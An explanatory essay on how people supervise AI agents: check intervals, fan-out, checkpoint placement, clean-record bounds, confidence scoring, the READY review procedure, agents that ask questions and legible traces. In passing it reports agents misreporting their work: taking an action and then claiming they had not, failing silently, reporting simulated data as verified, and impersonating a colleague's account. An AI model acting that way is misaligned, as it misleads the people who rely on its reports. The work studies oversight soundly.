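A supervisor who looks less often also discovers failures later. The average delay is about 24 minutes with looks every 49 minutes, and 49 minutes with looks every 98. The longer delay is acceptable if damage accumulates steadily and someone can repair it. But if the damage becomes permanent after an hour, a supervisor who looks every 49 minutes catches every failure in time, while one who looks every 98 minutes catches only 61%. To catch them all, the supervisor has to look at least once an hour, however rarely the agent fails. Premise 3 is therefore hard to satisfy for agents that can do permanent damage, even very reliable ones.

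### Fewer failures and predictable failures

The formula includes the agent's failure rate but has no term for predictability. A supervisor needs to check an agent less often if it fails less often, even if nobody can predict when the remaining failures will happen. That saving comes from accuracy, so it shouldn't be counted as a benefit of predictability.

A supervisor who knows when failures are likely can spend less time looking, even if the number of failures stays the same. Suppose an agent still fails once in 10 hours, but four fifths of its failures occur in the one fifth of its working time that it spends changing a database. Its failure rate is 0.4 per hour during database work and 0.025 per hour otherwise. The best intervals between looks are 24 minutes during database work and 98 minutes otherwise, and the supervisor spends an average of 2.0 minutes per hour looking instead of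 2.4.

| Agent | Best interval between looks | Minutes of looking per hour | Minutes of looking and repair per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 10 hours, at random | 49 minutes | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Fails once in 40 hours, at random | 98 minutes | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Fails once in 10 hours, with 80% of failures in a known fifth of its time | 24 minutes in that fifth, 98 in the rest | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Fails once in 10 hours, with all failures in a known fifth of its time | 22 minutes in that fifth, no looks in the rest | 1.1 | 2.2 |
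| Fails once in 10 hours, at random, but a look takes 1 minute | 35 minutes | 1.7 | 3.5 |

In this example, knowing fairly well when failures will come saves 20%. Knowing exactly when they will come saves 55%, slightly more than eliminating three quarters of the failures. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how few failures fall outside the predicted times. The supervisor gets none of it without knowing which times are risky, and an agent's consistency alone doesn't provide that knowledge.

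An agent can also report its own failures. If it stops and asks for help in three quarters of the cases where it would have gone wrong, only a quarter are silent, and the supervisor can look half as often. The agent doesn't have to become more capable, but the supervisor has to answer its questions. The same logic applies to using an agent's confidence to choose which finished tasks to check.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a clearer trace. Halving the length of each look reduces total looking time by only 29%, because shorter looks make it worthwhile to look more often. The rest of the benefit is less repair work.

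### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have approached the same problem by asking how long a person can safely leave a machine alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this neglect time: how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define interaction time as how long a person needs to bring the robot back to its best performance. Together these give the fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage:

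agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, the person can attend to three others in the meantime, for a fan-out of four. An agent that needs a 2-minute look every 49 minutes gives a fan-out of about 25. In the earlier example, repairs take an average of 2 more minutes per interval, which doubles the interaction time and reduces the fan-out to about 13.

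Crandall and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the person to attend to all the others. One agent that needs help every 10 minutes can therefore make a team unmanageable, even if the rest could run alone for hours. People also need time to recall what each robot was doing, and the robot's performance can decline further in the meantime.

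A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich observe that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Olsen and Wood tested this in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots that searched a maze. People kept an average of 2.54 simple robots active at the slowest speed and only 0.89 at three times that speed. The number of active robots multiplied by their speed is nearly the same in both cases, so using more of the slower robots didn't cover more ground. Similarly, an AI agent that took an hour to do ten minutes' work would have a higher fan-out without getting more done.

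More capable robots increased fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep active at once. In a maze with many obstacles, eight people competing for prizes each kept an average of 1.46 robots active when the robots stopped at any obstacle, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. With fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.09. Fan-out measured on one set of tasks can therefore be misleading for harder or easier ones.

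Olsen and Wood first tried to predict neglect time by placing robots at random and timing how long they could run. This consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone. Some users saw a dead end coming and redirected the robot early. Others didn't trust the robot to deal with small problems, so they gave it short, safe goals. This gives premise 2 some support, because robots that could have run longer still took up attention when people couldn't rely on them.

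Robotaxi companies now have many vehicles for each remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. This ratio may differ from the fan-out, because some vehicles may be parked and assistants may spend part of their shift waiting for requests. If the two were equal, a vehicle could run alone for 42 times as long as an assistant spends helping it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Nobody outside the companies can therefore calculate a neglect time.

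Waymo's figures imply that remote assistance averages at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week. That limit excludes the time of any other staff who look after the vehicles.

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions that the driving software sends when it needs help, rather than watching the vehicles continuously. This works only if the software detects that it needs help and the assistant gives good advice. According to Senator Markey's office, US safety investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

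### Where to pause a long task

The interval formula treats an agent's work as a continuous stream, but in a single long task an early mistake can spoil every later step, so the timing of checks matters as well as their number. Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents. When a result was wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

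The researchers modeled this pattern. Each step has some probability of being correct, and every step after a mistake also counts as wrong. For each gap between checks, the model adds the time needed to confirm the latest result, the expected time to search the steps since the last check, and the expected time for the agent to redo its work. It works backwards from the final step to find the schedule with the lowest total. The checks are further apart when confirming a result is slow, and closer together when searching or redoing work is slow.

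A supervisor can check far less often when each step is more likely to be right. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step had at most a 70% chance of being right. The number of checks dropped quickly once accuracy passed 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end was best, although about 15% of runs would still contain an error.

In the simulations, the model concentrated its checks on four steps in the middle when those were especially error-prone. When all steps were equally reliable, its schedule was only slightly faster than placing about the same number of checks at random. As in the database example, the gain from better timing depends on some parts of the work being riskier than others and on someone knowing which ones.

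Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks during the task reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, compared with one check at the end. They shortened it by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

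The 13.5% saving is in total time, most of which people spent waiting for the agent. Confirming took 13% of the time and searching for errors 9%. Intermediate checks reduced the time spent searching by 17%, or about 4 seconds per task, but people spent more time confirming. So although they finished sooner, they may have given the task more attention overall. Every trial in the main comparison contained an error. At the accuracies used to set the schedules, about a third of runs would contain none, and in those runs the extra checks would only add time.

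The model also assumes that people recognise an error when they look, but in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, they missed one. It counts only lost time, so it could leave an agent unchecked just before the agent sends money or deletes a file. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before such actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

### What a clean record proves

One participant compared the agent to a new employee, who could show only the finished work after doing the task correctly several times. Several successes are weak evidence, however. If an agent fails on a proportion *p* of tasks, independently each time, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

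upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Tasks checked, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could be zero or close to 1%. At 1%, the supervisor should expect about three failures in the next 300 tasks. One failure in the first 300 would have raised that upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

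A record like this can justify looking less often. If each task takes an hour, a failure rate of 1% per task means 0.01 failures per hour. With the same costs as before, the best interval between looks is about two and a half hours, compared with 49 minutes for an agent that fails once in 10 hours.

Only checked tasks count towards the record. A supervisor who checks one task in five has 60 clean results after 300 tasks, and the bound is nearly 5%. Checking fewer tasks therefore means taking longer to gather the evidence that would justify fewer checks. The bound also depends on how reliably the checks catch failures. If they miss one failure in five, the bound after 300 checked tasks rises to about 1.2%. If they never catch a certain type of failure, the record provides no evidence about how often it occurs.

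The tasks must also resemble the ones to come. If 290 of the 300 were simple edits and 10 were database changes, the bound for database changes is 26%. Repeating tasks doesn't solve this problem when an agent is consistent. Suppose an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and the supervisor runs 10 tasks 30 times each. The 300 clean results show that it can do those 10 tasks, but they count as only 10 results for predicting new tasks of the same kind. Each repetition would provide more information about a less consistent agent, because its runs would be closer to independent trials.

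Finally, the agent has to stay the same. A supervisor who checks five tasks a day needs 60 working days to check 300. If the developer replaces the underlying model every two months, the supervisor will have checked about 215 tasks before having to start again.

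## Confidence that shows which tasks to check

A clean record gives a supervisor one failure rate for a whole kind of task. That may justify checking fewer tasks, but it doesn't show which ones to check. The supervisor also needs a signal that varies from task to task. The easiest one to get is the agent's own confidence. When it finishes a task, the agent can state how likely its work is to be right, as a number. It can also stop to ask a question earlier, while it is still working, if it is unsure.

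### Scoring an agent's confidence

Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. They sort tasks into groups by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 50 tasks and gets 35 right, then states 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the average is 0.1 and the calibration score is 0.9.

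Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks an agent gets right from those it gets wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Suppose an agent succeeds on three tasks with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and fails on two with 70% and 50%. The success has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all five would worsen the agent's calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

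The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. For the same five tasks, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.25, which average 0.19. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this from 1 so that higher is better, giving 0.81. They use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability because an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success.

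An agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without showing which tasks it failed. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80 tasks out of 100. One states 80% confidence on every task. The other states 90% on 70 tasks and gets 63 of them right, then states 57% on the remaining 30 and gets 17 right.

| | Always states 80% | States 90% or 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.72 |
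| Brier score (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Failures found by reviewing the 30 least confident tasks | 6 on average, since all tie | 13 |

The supervisor of the second agent finds more than twice as many failures in the same 30 reviews. Yet the two agents are equally well calibrated, and their Brier scores differ by only 0.02. A developer who publishes either score without AUROC leaves out the figure that matters most for choosing which tasks to check.

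Calibration still matters when a supervisor has no scored tasks and has to take the agent's stated confidence at face value. If the agent states 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time, the supervisor will skip reviews they should have done. With enough scored tasks, the supervisor can measure the real success rate at each confidence level and use that instead of the stated figure.

### What current agents' confidence is worth

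After each task, Rabanser and colleagues showed the agent its own history and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Reading the model's internal probabilities or training a separate model to predict failure may work better. But people who use commercial models through the ordinary interfaces usually can't access the internals, and few have the data to train a predictor.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude family. On GAIA's web-research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently understated its chances of success. On τ-bench, the airline customer-service test, every agent was severely overconfident, although the newer Claude models were somewhat less so than the rest.

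Discrimination has improved less than calibration. On GAIA it has barely improved, and some of the most recent models do worse than their predecessors. On τ-bench it has generally risen, but from a very low level. For most models on τ-bench, accepting only the tasks with the highest stated confidence gave no better success rate than accepting tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, so small differences between models mean little. As with the agent that always states 80%, newer models' confidence is generally closer to their overall success rate but little better at showing which tasks they will complete.

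Errors in the answer key also affect these scores. When Rabanser and colleagues restored the 24 τ-bench tasks with known errors, the agents looked worse calibrated, because an agent that was confident and right could still be marked wrong. An organisation that uses its own past work to test an agent will have the same problem wherever its records are wrong.

### Choosing how much to review

Chatrath and colleagues turn confidence into a rule for reviewing finished work. Their framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), starts from an agent, a set of cases with known answers and a reliability target. The version they tested has five steps:

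1. The agent completes every case alone, and the evaluators record its stated confidence and whether it was right.
2. The evaluators split the cases at random into a development half and a held-out half.
3. On the development half, they try each possible threshold. They accept work at or above it, send the rest to a human reviewer, and estimate the reliability of the combined system.
4. They choose the cheapest threshold that beats the target by a safety margin, which was five percentage points in their study.
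5. They freeze that threshold and apply it to the held-out half. The agent qualifies only if the 95% lower confidence bound on reliability reaches the target.

The estimate in step 3 is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of work accepted without review, *a* is the success rate of that accepted work, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The agent costs the same to run whatever the threshold, so if every review costs the same, the cheapest threshold is the one that sends the fewest cases to a person. The procedure doesn't need calibrated confidence, because it sets the threshold from results. It needs confidence that puts cases in a useful order.

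This example uses the two agents in the table, with *h* at 0.95 and a target of 0.90, and leaves out the safety margin and the confidence bound. One agent always states 80% confidence, so the reviewer can only pick tasks at random, and accepted work is right 80% of the time. If the reviewer accepts a share *c* of the tasks unchecked, overall accuracy is 0.80*c* + 0.95(1 − *c*), which reaches 0.90 when *c* is one third. The reviewer therefore has to check 67% of the tasks. Accepting the 70% of tasks on which the other agent is confident gives 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.915, so reviewing the remaining 30% is enough.

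At a target of 0.93, the two shares rise to 87% and 60%, and the saving falls from more than half to less than a third. No threshold can raise either agent above 0.95, because reviewed work is right at most 95% of the time and the agent's unreviewed work is right less often than that.

### Sixteen systems on clinical audits

Each of the 750 patient-record audits in the READY study had one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. Chatrath and colleagues set the target at 76% and assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were only 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.68, respectively.

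With the margin, each system had to reach 81% on the development half. By the same formula, reviewers picking cases at random would have had to check about 48% of them for either system. Using Sonnet 5's confidence to choose cases instead cut the reviews by roughly 40%, and using GPT-5.4's cut them by less than 20%. Both reductions are smaller than in the example with two agents.

Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated (correlation −0.12). Qwen-3.7-Plus had one of the lowest accuracies, 66.4%, and the best AUROC, 0.71. An organisation that chooses an agent by accuracy alone therefore learns almost nothing about how well the agent's confidence will show which tasks to check.

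Good discrimination doesn't guarantee a low review share either. MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy as Qwen-3.7-Plus and a lower AUROC, yet it needed review on 33.9% of cases, compared with 61.9% for Qwen. Systems report confidence at a few distinct values, such as 85% or 90%, and a threshold can only fall between those values. Qwen's next usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. At a target of 80%, the two systems needed review on almost the same share of cases.

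GLM-5.2 was the one system that failed to qualify. It tied for the highest accuracy on the development half, 75.7%, so the procedure chose a threshold that sent only 10.9% of cases to review. On the held-out half, its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just over the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Perfect reviewers would have added only about one point to that, since they would have seen so few cases. The figures for each verdict imply that GLM-5.2 was right on only about 71% of the held-out cases, so its accuracy on the development half was misleadingly high. Thresholds chosen without the safety margin often fail like this. Across a range of targets, only 46% of them qualified, compared with 95% of those chosen with the margin.

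Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to a reviewer, which amounts to not deploying it. It stated only five levels of confidence across the 750 cases, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement on the development half. Bad luck also played a part. A threshold the procedure had chosen for a lower target sent 33.6% of cases to review and reached 83.8% on the held-out half, with a lower bound of 80.8%, which would have easily cleared 76%.

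Confidence was most useful when the accuracy target was only slightly above what the agent could reach alone. The 76% target is modest, since it lets the combined system get nearly one audit in four wrong, and several agents come close to it alone. With a target of 80%, Sonnet 5 needed review on 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 59.2%. At 85%, every system needed review on more than 90% of cases, partly because the assumed reviewers are right only 90% of the time.

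The type of verdict worked about as well as stated confidence for choosing which cases to check. Chatrath and colleagues tried a rule that sent every "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to review and applied the confidence threshold only to the others. Averaged over all systems and targets, this rule required review of 48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. The agents were right on 49% of the indeterminate verdicts and 76% of the definite ones. Stated confidence still helped to sort cases within each type of verdict, so a supervisor would probably do best to combine the two. But a supervisor who knows which types of answer an agent tends to get wrong can avoid a good deal of checking without asking for its confidence.

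### How much depends on the reviewers

Nobody reviewed the audits in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed a 90% success rate for every case, regardless of difficulty. They acknowledge that this may be too simple, since the cases an agent doubts may also be harder for people.

Holding *h* fixed assumes that reviewers catch a larger share of errors when the agent is better at choosing which cases to send them. On the held-out half, the reported figures imply that Sonnet 5 had been right on about 55% of the cases it sent to review. To raise that to 90%, reviewers would have to correct nearly 80% of the errors without spoiling any right answers. If the cases had been selected at random, 75% would already have been right, and reviewers would have needed to correct only 60% of the errors. Reviewers may catch a larger share when errors are common, since finding them often may keep people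 alert, but there is no way to tell from the study.

The same issue arises in the example with two agents. For the agent that always states 80%, an *h* of 0.95 means that reviewers correct three quarters of the errors they see. If they also correct three quarters of the other agent's errors, reviewing 30% of its tasks gives a reliability of 0.8975, slightly below the target, and reviewing 33% is enough to meet it. Good discrimination then saves half the reviews instead of slightly more than half.

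In the clinical study the comparison is more sensitive. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other values for the reviewers' success rate:

| Assumed success rate of review | Claude Sonnet 5, share reviewed | GPT-5.4, share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The two systems are nearly equal with perfect reviewers but 27 points apart with mediocre ones. At an 80% success rate, nine of the 16 systems needed review on every case. Good discrimination therefore matters most when reviewers are weakest, because each review then achieves less and badly sorted cases require many more reviews.

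Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers corrected far fewer errors. With its threshold unchanged, it would need only 68% of reviewed cases to be correct after review, which means correcting fewer than a third of the errors. GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%, which means correcting more than half.

The amount of review needed also depends on how success is defined. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent made a disqualifying mistake in how it reached its verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, Sonnet 5 needed review on 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 46.9%, half the previous gap between them. Two Gemini systems went from needing review on about 38% of cases to needing it on all of them.

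### Agents that stop and ask

A confidence threshold applies only to finished work. An agent that detects its own uncertainty during a task can stop and ask the supervisor before it does any damage. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can already ask questions, but they may not do so at the right moments.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks to test this. In each pair, one task is sound and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. Seventeen models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks but refused or asked on only 59.1% of the changed ones. If agents caught 59% of their real failures this way, then by the interval formula the supervisor would have to look about 64% as often as before. This estimate is only a rough guide, because real tasks rarely contain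 such neatly planted problems.

Models that were better at doing the task were no better at stopping when they should. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly on 91.7% of sound tasks but held back on only 43.6% of unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). The models were not noticeably more careful when a task required them to change something than when it only required a report.

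Some of the failures would mislead a supervisor who reads only the final message. In 2.6% of the tasks where the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then said it had not. In another 17.8%, it did no harm but never reported the problem, which leaves the supervisor with an unfinished task and no explanation. In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared only during the work, a tool had already returned the evidence and the agent went ahead anyway, so more information would not have helped.

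*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents ask about. It uses 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed or made unclear, so that no agent could pass without asking about every gap. A language model played the human and answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. Each agent had three attempts. With all the information supplied, the models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to ask for it, they passed 5% to 39% of the database tasks, and every model passed less than 10% of the coding tasks.

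Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the databases, where it resolved 61% of the gaps and 54% of its questions were on target. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only about 14% of the time. With nearly four gaps per task, these rates also imply at least four questions per task, almost half of which would interrupt the person without helping the agent. GPT-5.4 asked fewer questions and resolved only 23% of the gaps.

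A supervisor can't avoid these interruptions by collecting all the questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description and the chance to ask questions, it resolved 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. The agent could spot most gaps only after looking at the database. Contradictions were the main exception, since the conflicting statements were often next to each other in the instructions.

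The supervisor's wording of the task also matters. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that several models could otherwise complete. On one set of tool-use tasks, removing a single piece cut success rates from 87–100% to 45–61%. Letting the agents ask questions recovered 11 to 32 percentage points. Vague wording could do more harm than leaving the detail out. When the task said "the file" instead of giving a file name, agents often picked one and continued confidently, whereas they noticed more easily when the detail was missing altogether.

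### Whether the questions come in time

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how long an answer stays useful. They left information out of a task, let the agent start, and supplied what was missing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. On short tool-use tasks, timing mattered most when the goal was unclear. Agents solved 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they learned the goal at the 10% mark, 50% at the 30% mark and 39% at the 70% mark. Agents that never learned it solved 40%. Answers about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, stayed useful for longer but no longer helped by the 90% mark.

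Learning the goal late did less harm in code repair. Agents that learned it at the 90% mark still solved 71% of those tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This is probably because an agent can rewrite code at the end, but has little room to recover after spending most of a short task on the wrong tools. A late question is therefore often worth answering, at least where the work is easy to redo.

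The same researchers recorded when three models from late 2025 asked questions unprompted, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of the models asks at the best time. Results from the short tool-use tasks seem to support this for questions about the goal, but the sessions came from a different benchmark, which simulates office work. Agents rarely succeeded on that benchmark even with full instructions, and learning the goal made no clear difference at any point. The evidence that the questions came too late is therefore indirect. Gemini 3 Flash's failure to ask anything in 100 sessions with incomplete instructions is stronger evidence of a problem.

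In all these tests, a language model or a script answered the agent's questions immediately and correctly. The tests measure how much asking helps the agent, but not the burden on the supervisor. Questions interrupt the supervisor and cause delays, and Pu and colleagues point out that an agent loses trust by asking too often. A busy person may also answer late or wrongly.

Developers can train agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, small by current standards, rewarding it for resolving gaps and penalizing it for questions that missed them. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on one kind of task also improved its results on the other. This directly supports premise 1. However, every useless question received the same penalty, which did not account for how many agents a person has to watch.

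## Records of agent work that people can check quickly

A supervisor can use an agent's confidence and questions to choose which tasks to check, but each check still takes time and may miss a failure. Both problems depend partly on legibility, or how easily a person can follow and judge the agent's work. More legible work could shorten each check or help people catch more failures in the same time. It could also make people more confident in their judgement without doing either.

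### Legible and predictable motion

Roboticists separated legibility from predictability before language-model agents existed. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call a robot's motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

In their example, a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two objects. The predictable motion goes straight to it. The legible motion swings out to the right first, which takes longer but soon rules out the object on the left. If the observer considers both objects equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

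P(right | motion) = P(motion | right) / (P(motion | right) + P(motion | left))

Predictability depends on the probability of the motion given the goal, and legibility depends on the probability of the goal given the motion. Suppose an observer expects a robot reaching for the right-hand object to start straight ahead 50% of the time and to swing right 10% of the time. For the left-hand object, the figures are 40% and 1%. After a straight start, the observer is 56% sure that the goal is the right-hand object. After a swing to the right, they are 91% sure, even though they considered that motion one-fifth as likely as a straight start for that goal.

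Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the prediction that predictability and legibility can conflict. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerating a robot's motion helped people infer its goal, but only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the motion confused people and made them less confident that they knew the goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort in a task that people and robots carried out together.

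A supervisor knows the agent's goal, because they set it, but not how the agent understood it. An agent that has to speed up a web page might rewrite a slow database query or remove the part of the page that needs it. If the agent begins by writing down what the page must still display, the supervisor can spot a misunderstanding early. This step takes more effort than starting on the task directly, and training a model to be legible can also make it less accurate.

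Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, summarise a taxonomy by Chakraborti and colleagues that adds a third property, explicability. Explicable behaviour fits the observer's expectations and appears to have a purpose. It may still be hard to predict, because several plans can make equal sense. Consistency differs from all three, since it compares separate runs:

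| Property | What a person can do if the agent has it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Find similar steps and results when the agent repeats a task |
| Predictability, in the roboticists' sense | Guess what the agent will do next, knowing its goal |
| Legibility, in the roboticists' sense | Infer the agent's goal from what it has done so far |
| Explicability | See a sensible purpose in what the agent does |

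An agent can do a task the same way every time and still be hard to follow, while another might do it differently each time and explain each approach clearly.

Making an agent easy to predict can also defeat the purpose of using it. Lepers and colleagues describe an agent that must minimise an observer's wrong guesses about where it will be next. It can stand still, or try to reach its goal with a 10% chance of success per attempt. The observer's best guess is always that the agent will stay where it is, so the agent can prevent all wrong guesses by never trying to reach its goal.

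### How people review a trajectory

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent operated a web browser through an interface called Magentic-UI. Its trace showed the plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions and a series of screenshots, followed by a final answer.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Many looked mainly at the final answer, and several checked further only when something in it seemed wrong. One participant said they read the summary first and, if anything looked inaccurate, clicked into it and compared the text with the screenshots. But a participant who noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website for aquarium prices decided to trust the answer anyway.

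Participants working with the agent often ended up with the wrong result. This happened in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium passes with daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, an assumption that affected the price.

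Participants found the trace long and repetitive, yet it left out much of what they needed. In most of the failed recipe tasks, the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section of relevant recipes. A list of actions doesn't draw attention to an action the agent never took, and it normally omits the sources the agent didn't consult and the other assumptions it could have made. Shorter summaries can hide even more, because the agent may carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible.

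A bad result may also appear long after the step that caused it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only the latest messages would have seen that the agent was waiting, but not the mistake that caused the wait.

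The same paper traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to failure. At the median, the error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and about two thirds of the run passed before it became visible. In 37 of 88 runs, it occurred before the step that human reviewers had labelled as decisive. A language model did the tracing and nobody has measured its agreement with human judges, so the exact figures are uncertain. They do suggest that reading backwards from a bad answer is slow. The people Zhou and colleagues watched read from the beginning and would usually have reached the error sooner.

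A reviewer might do better still by checking the middle of the run first to see which half contains the error, then repeating this within that half. Each check halves the remaining steps, so six checks are enough to find the first bad step in a run of 33. This works only if the reviewer can judge the state of the work from a single step and if errors persist once made. The second condition seems common, because none of the agents' attempts to recover in these 95 runs fully removed the error.

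In 68 of the 95 runs, a message or tool result contradicted the error before the final failure, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven of those. In 41 they never mentioned it. In another 19 they acknowledged it and carried on, as when an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A summary of the agent's own account would probably omit the contradictions the agent never mentioned, so a display that highlighted them would help a supervisor more.

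### Displays designed for checking

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. The citation summary was a short text with phrases that linked to screenshots. The specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and they always had access to the full trace.

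| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People using the flowchart caught the fewest wrong answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable or resembled what they would have done. The specification drew attention to the result instead, but some participants had trouble connecting it to the agent's steps and went back to the full trace to understand them.

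A display that takes longer to check can still take less time per failure caught. Participants spent an average of 7.1 minutes on each wrong answer with the flowchart, 4.9 with the citation summary and 9.0 with the specification. Dividing by the share of wrong answers they caught gives about 18, 9 and 14 minutes per failure caught. However, each display was used for a different set of three tasks, so easier tasks could explain much of the difference. The times also include thinking aloud.

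The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new display, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The new display kept the full trace and added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and tasks and set a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts of caught and accepted answers below are calculated from the averages they report.

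| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
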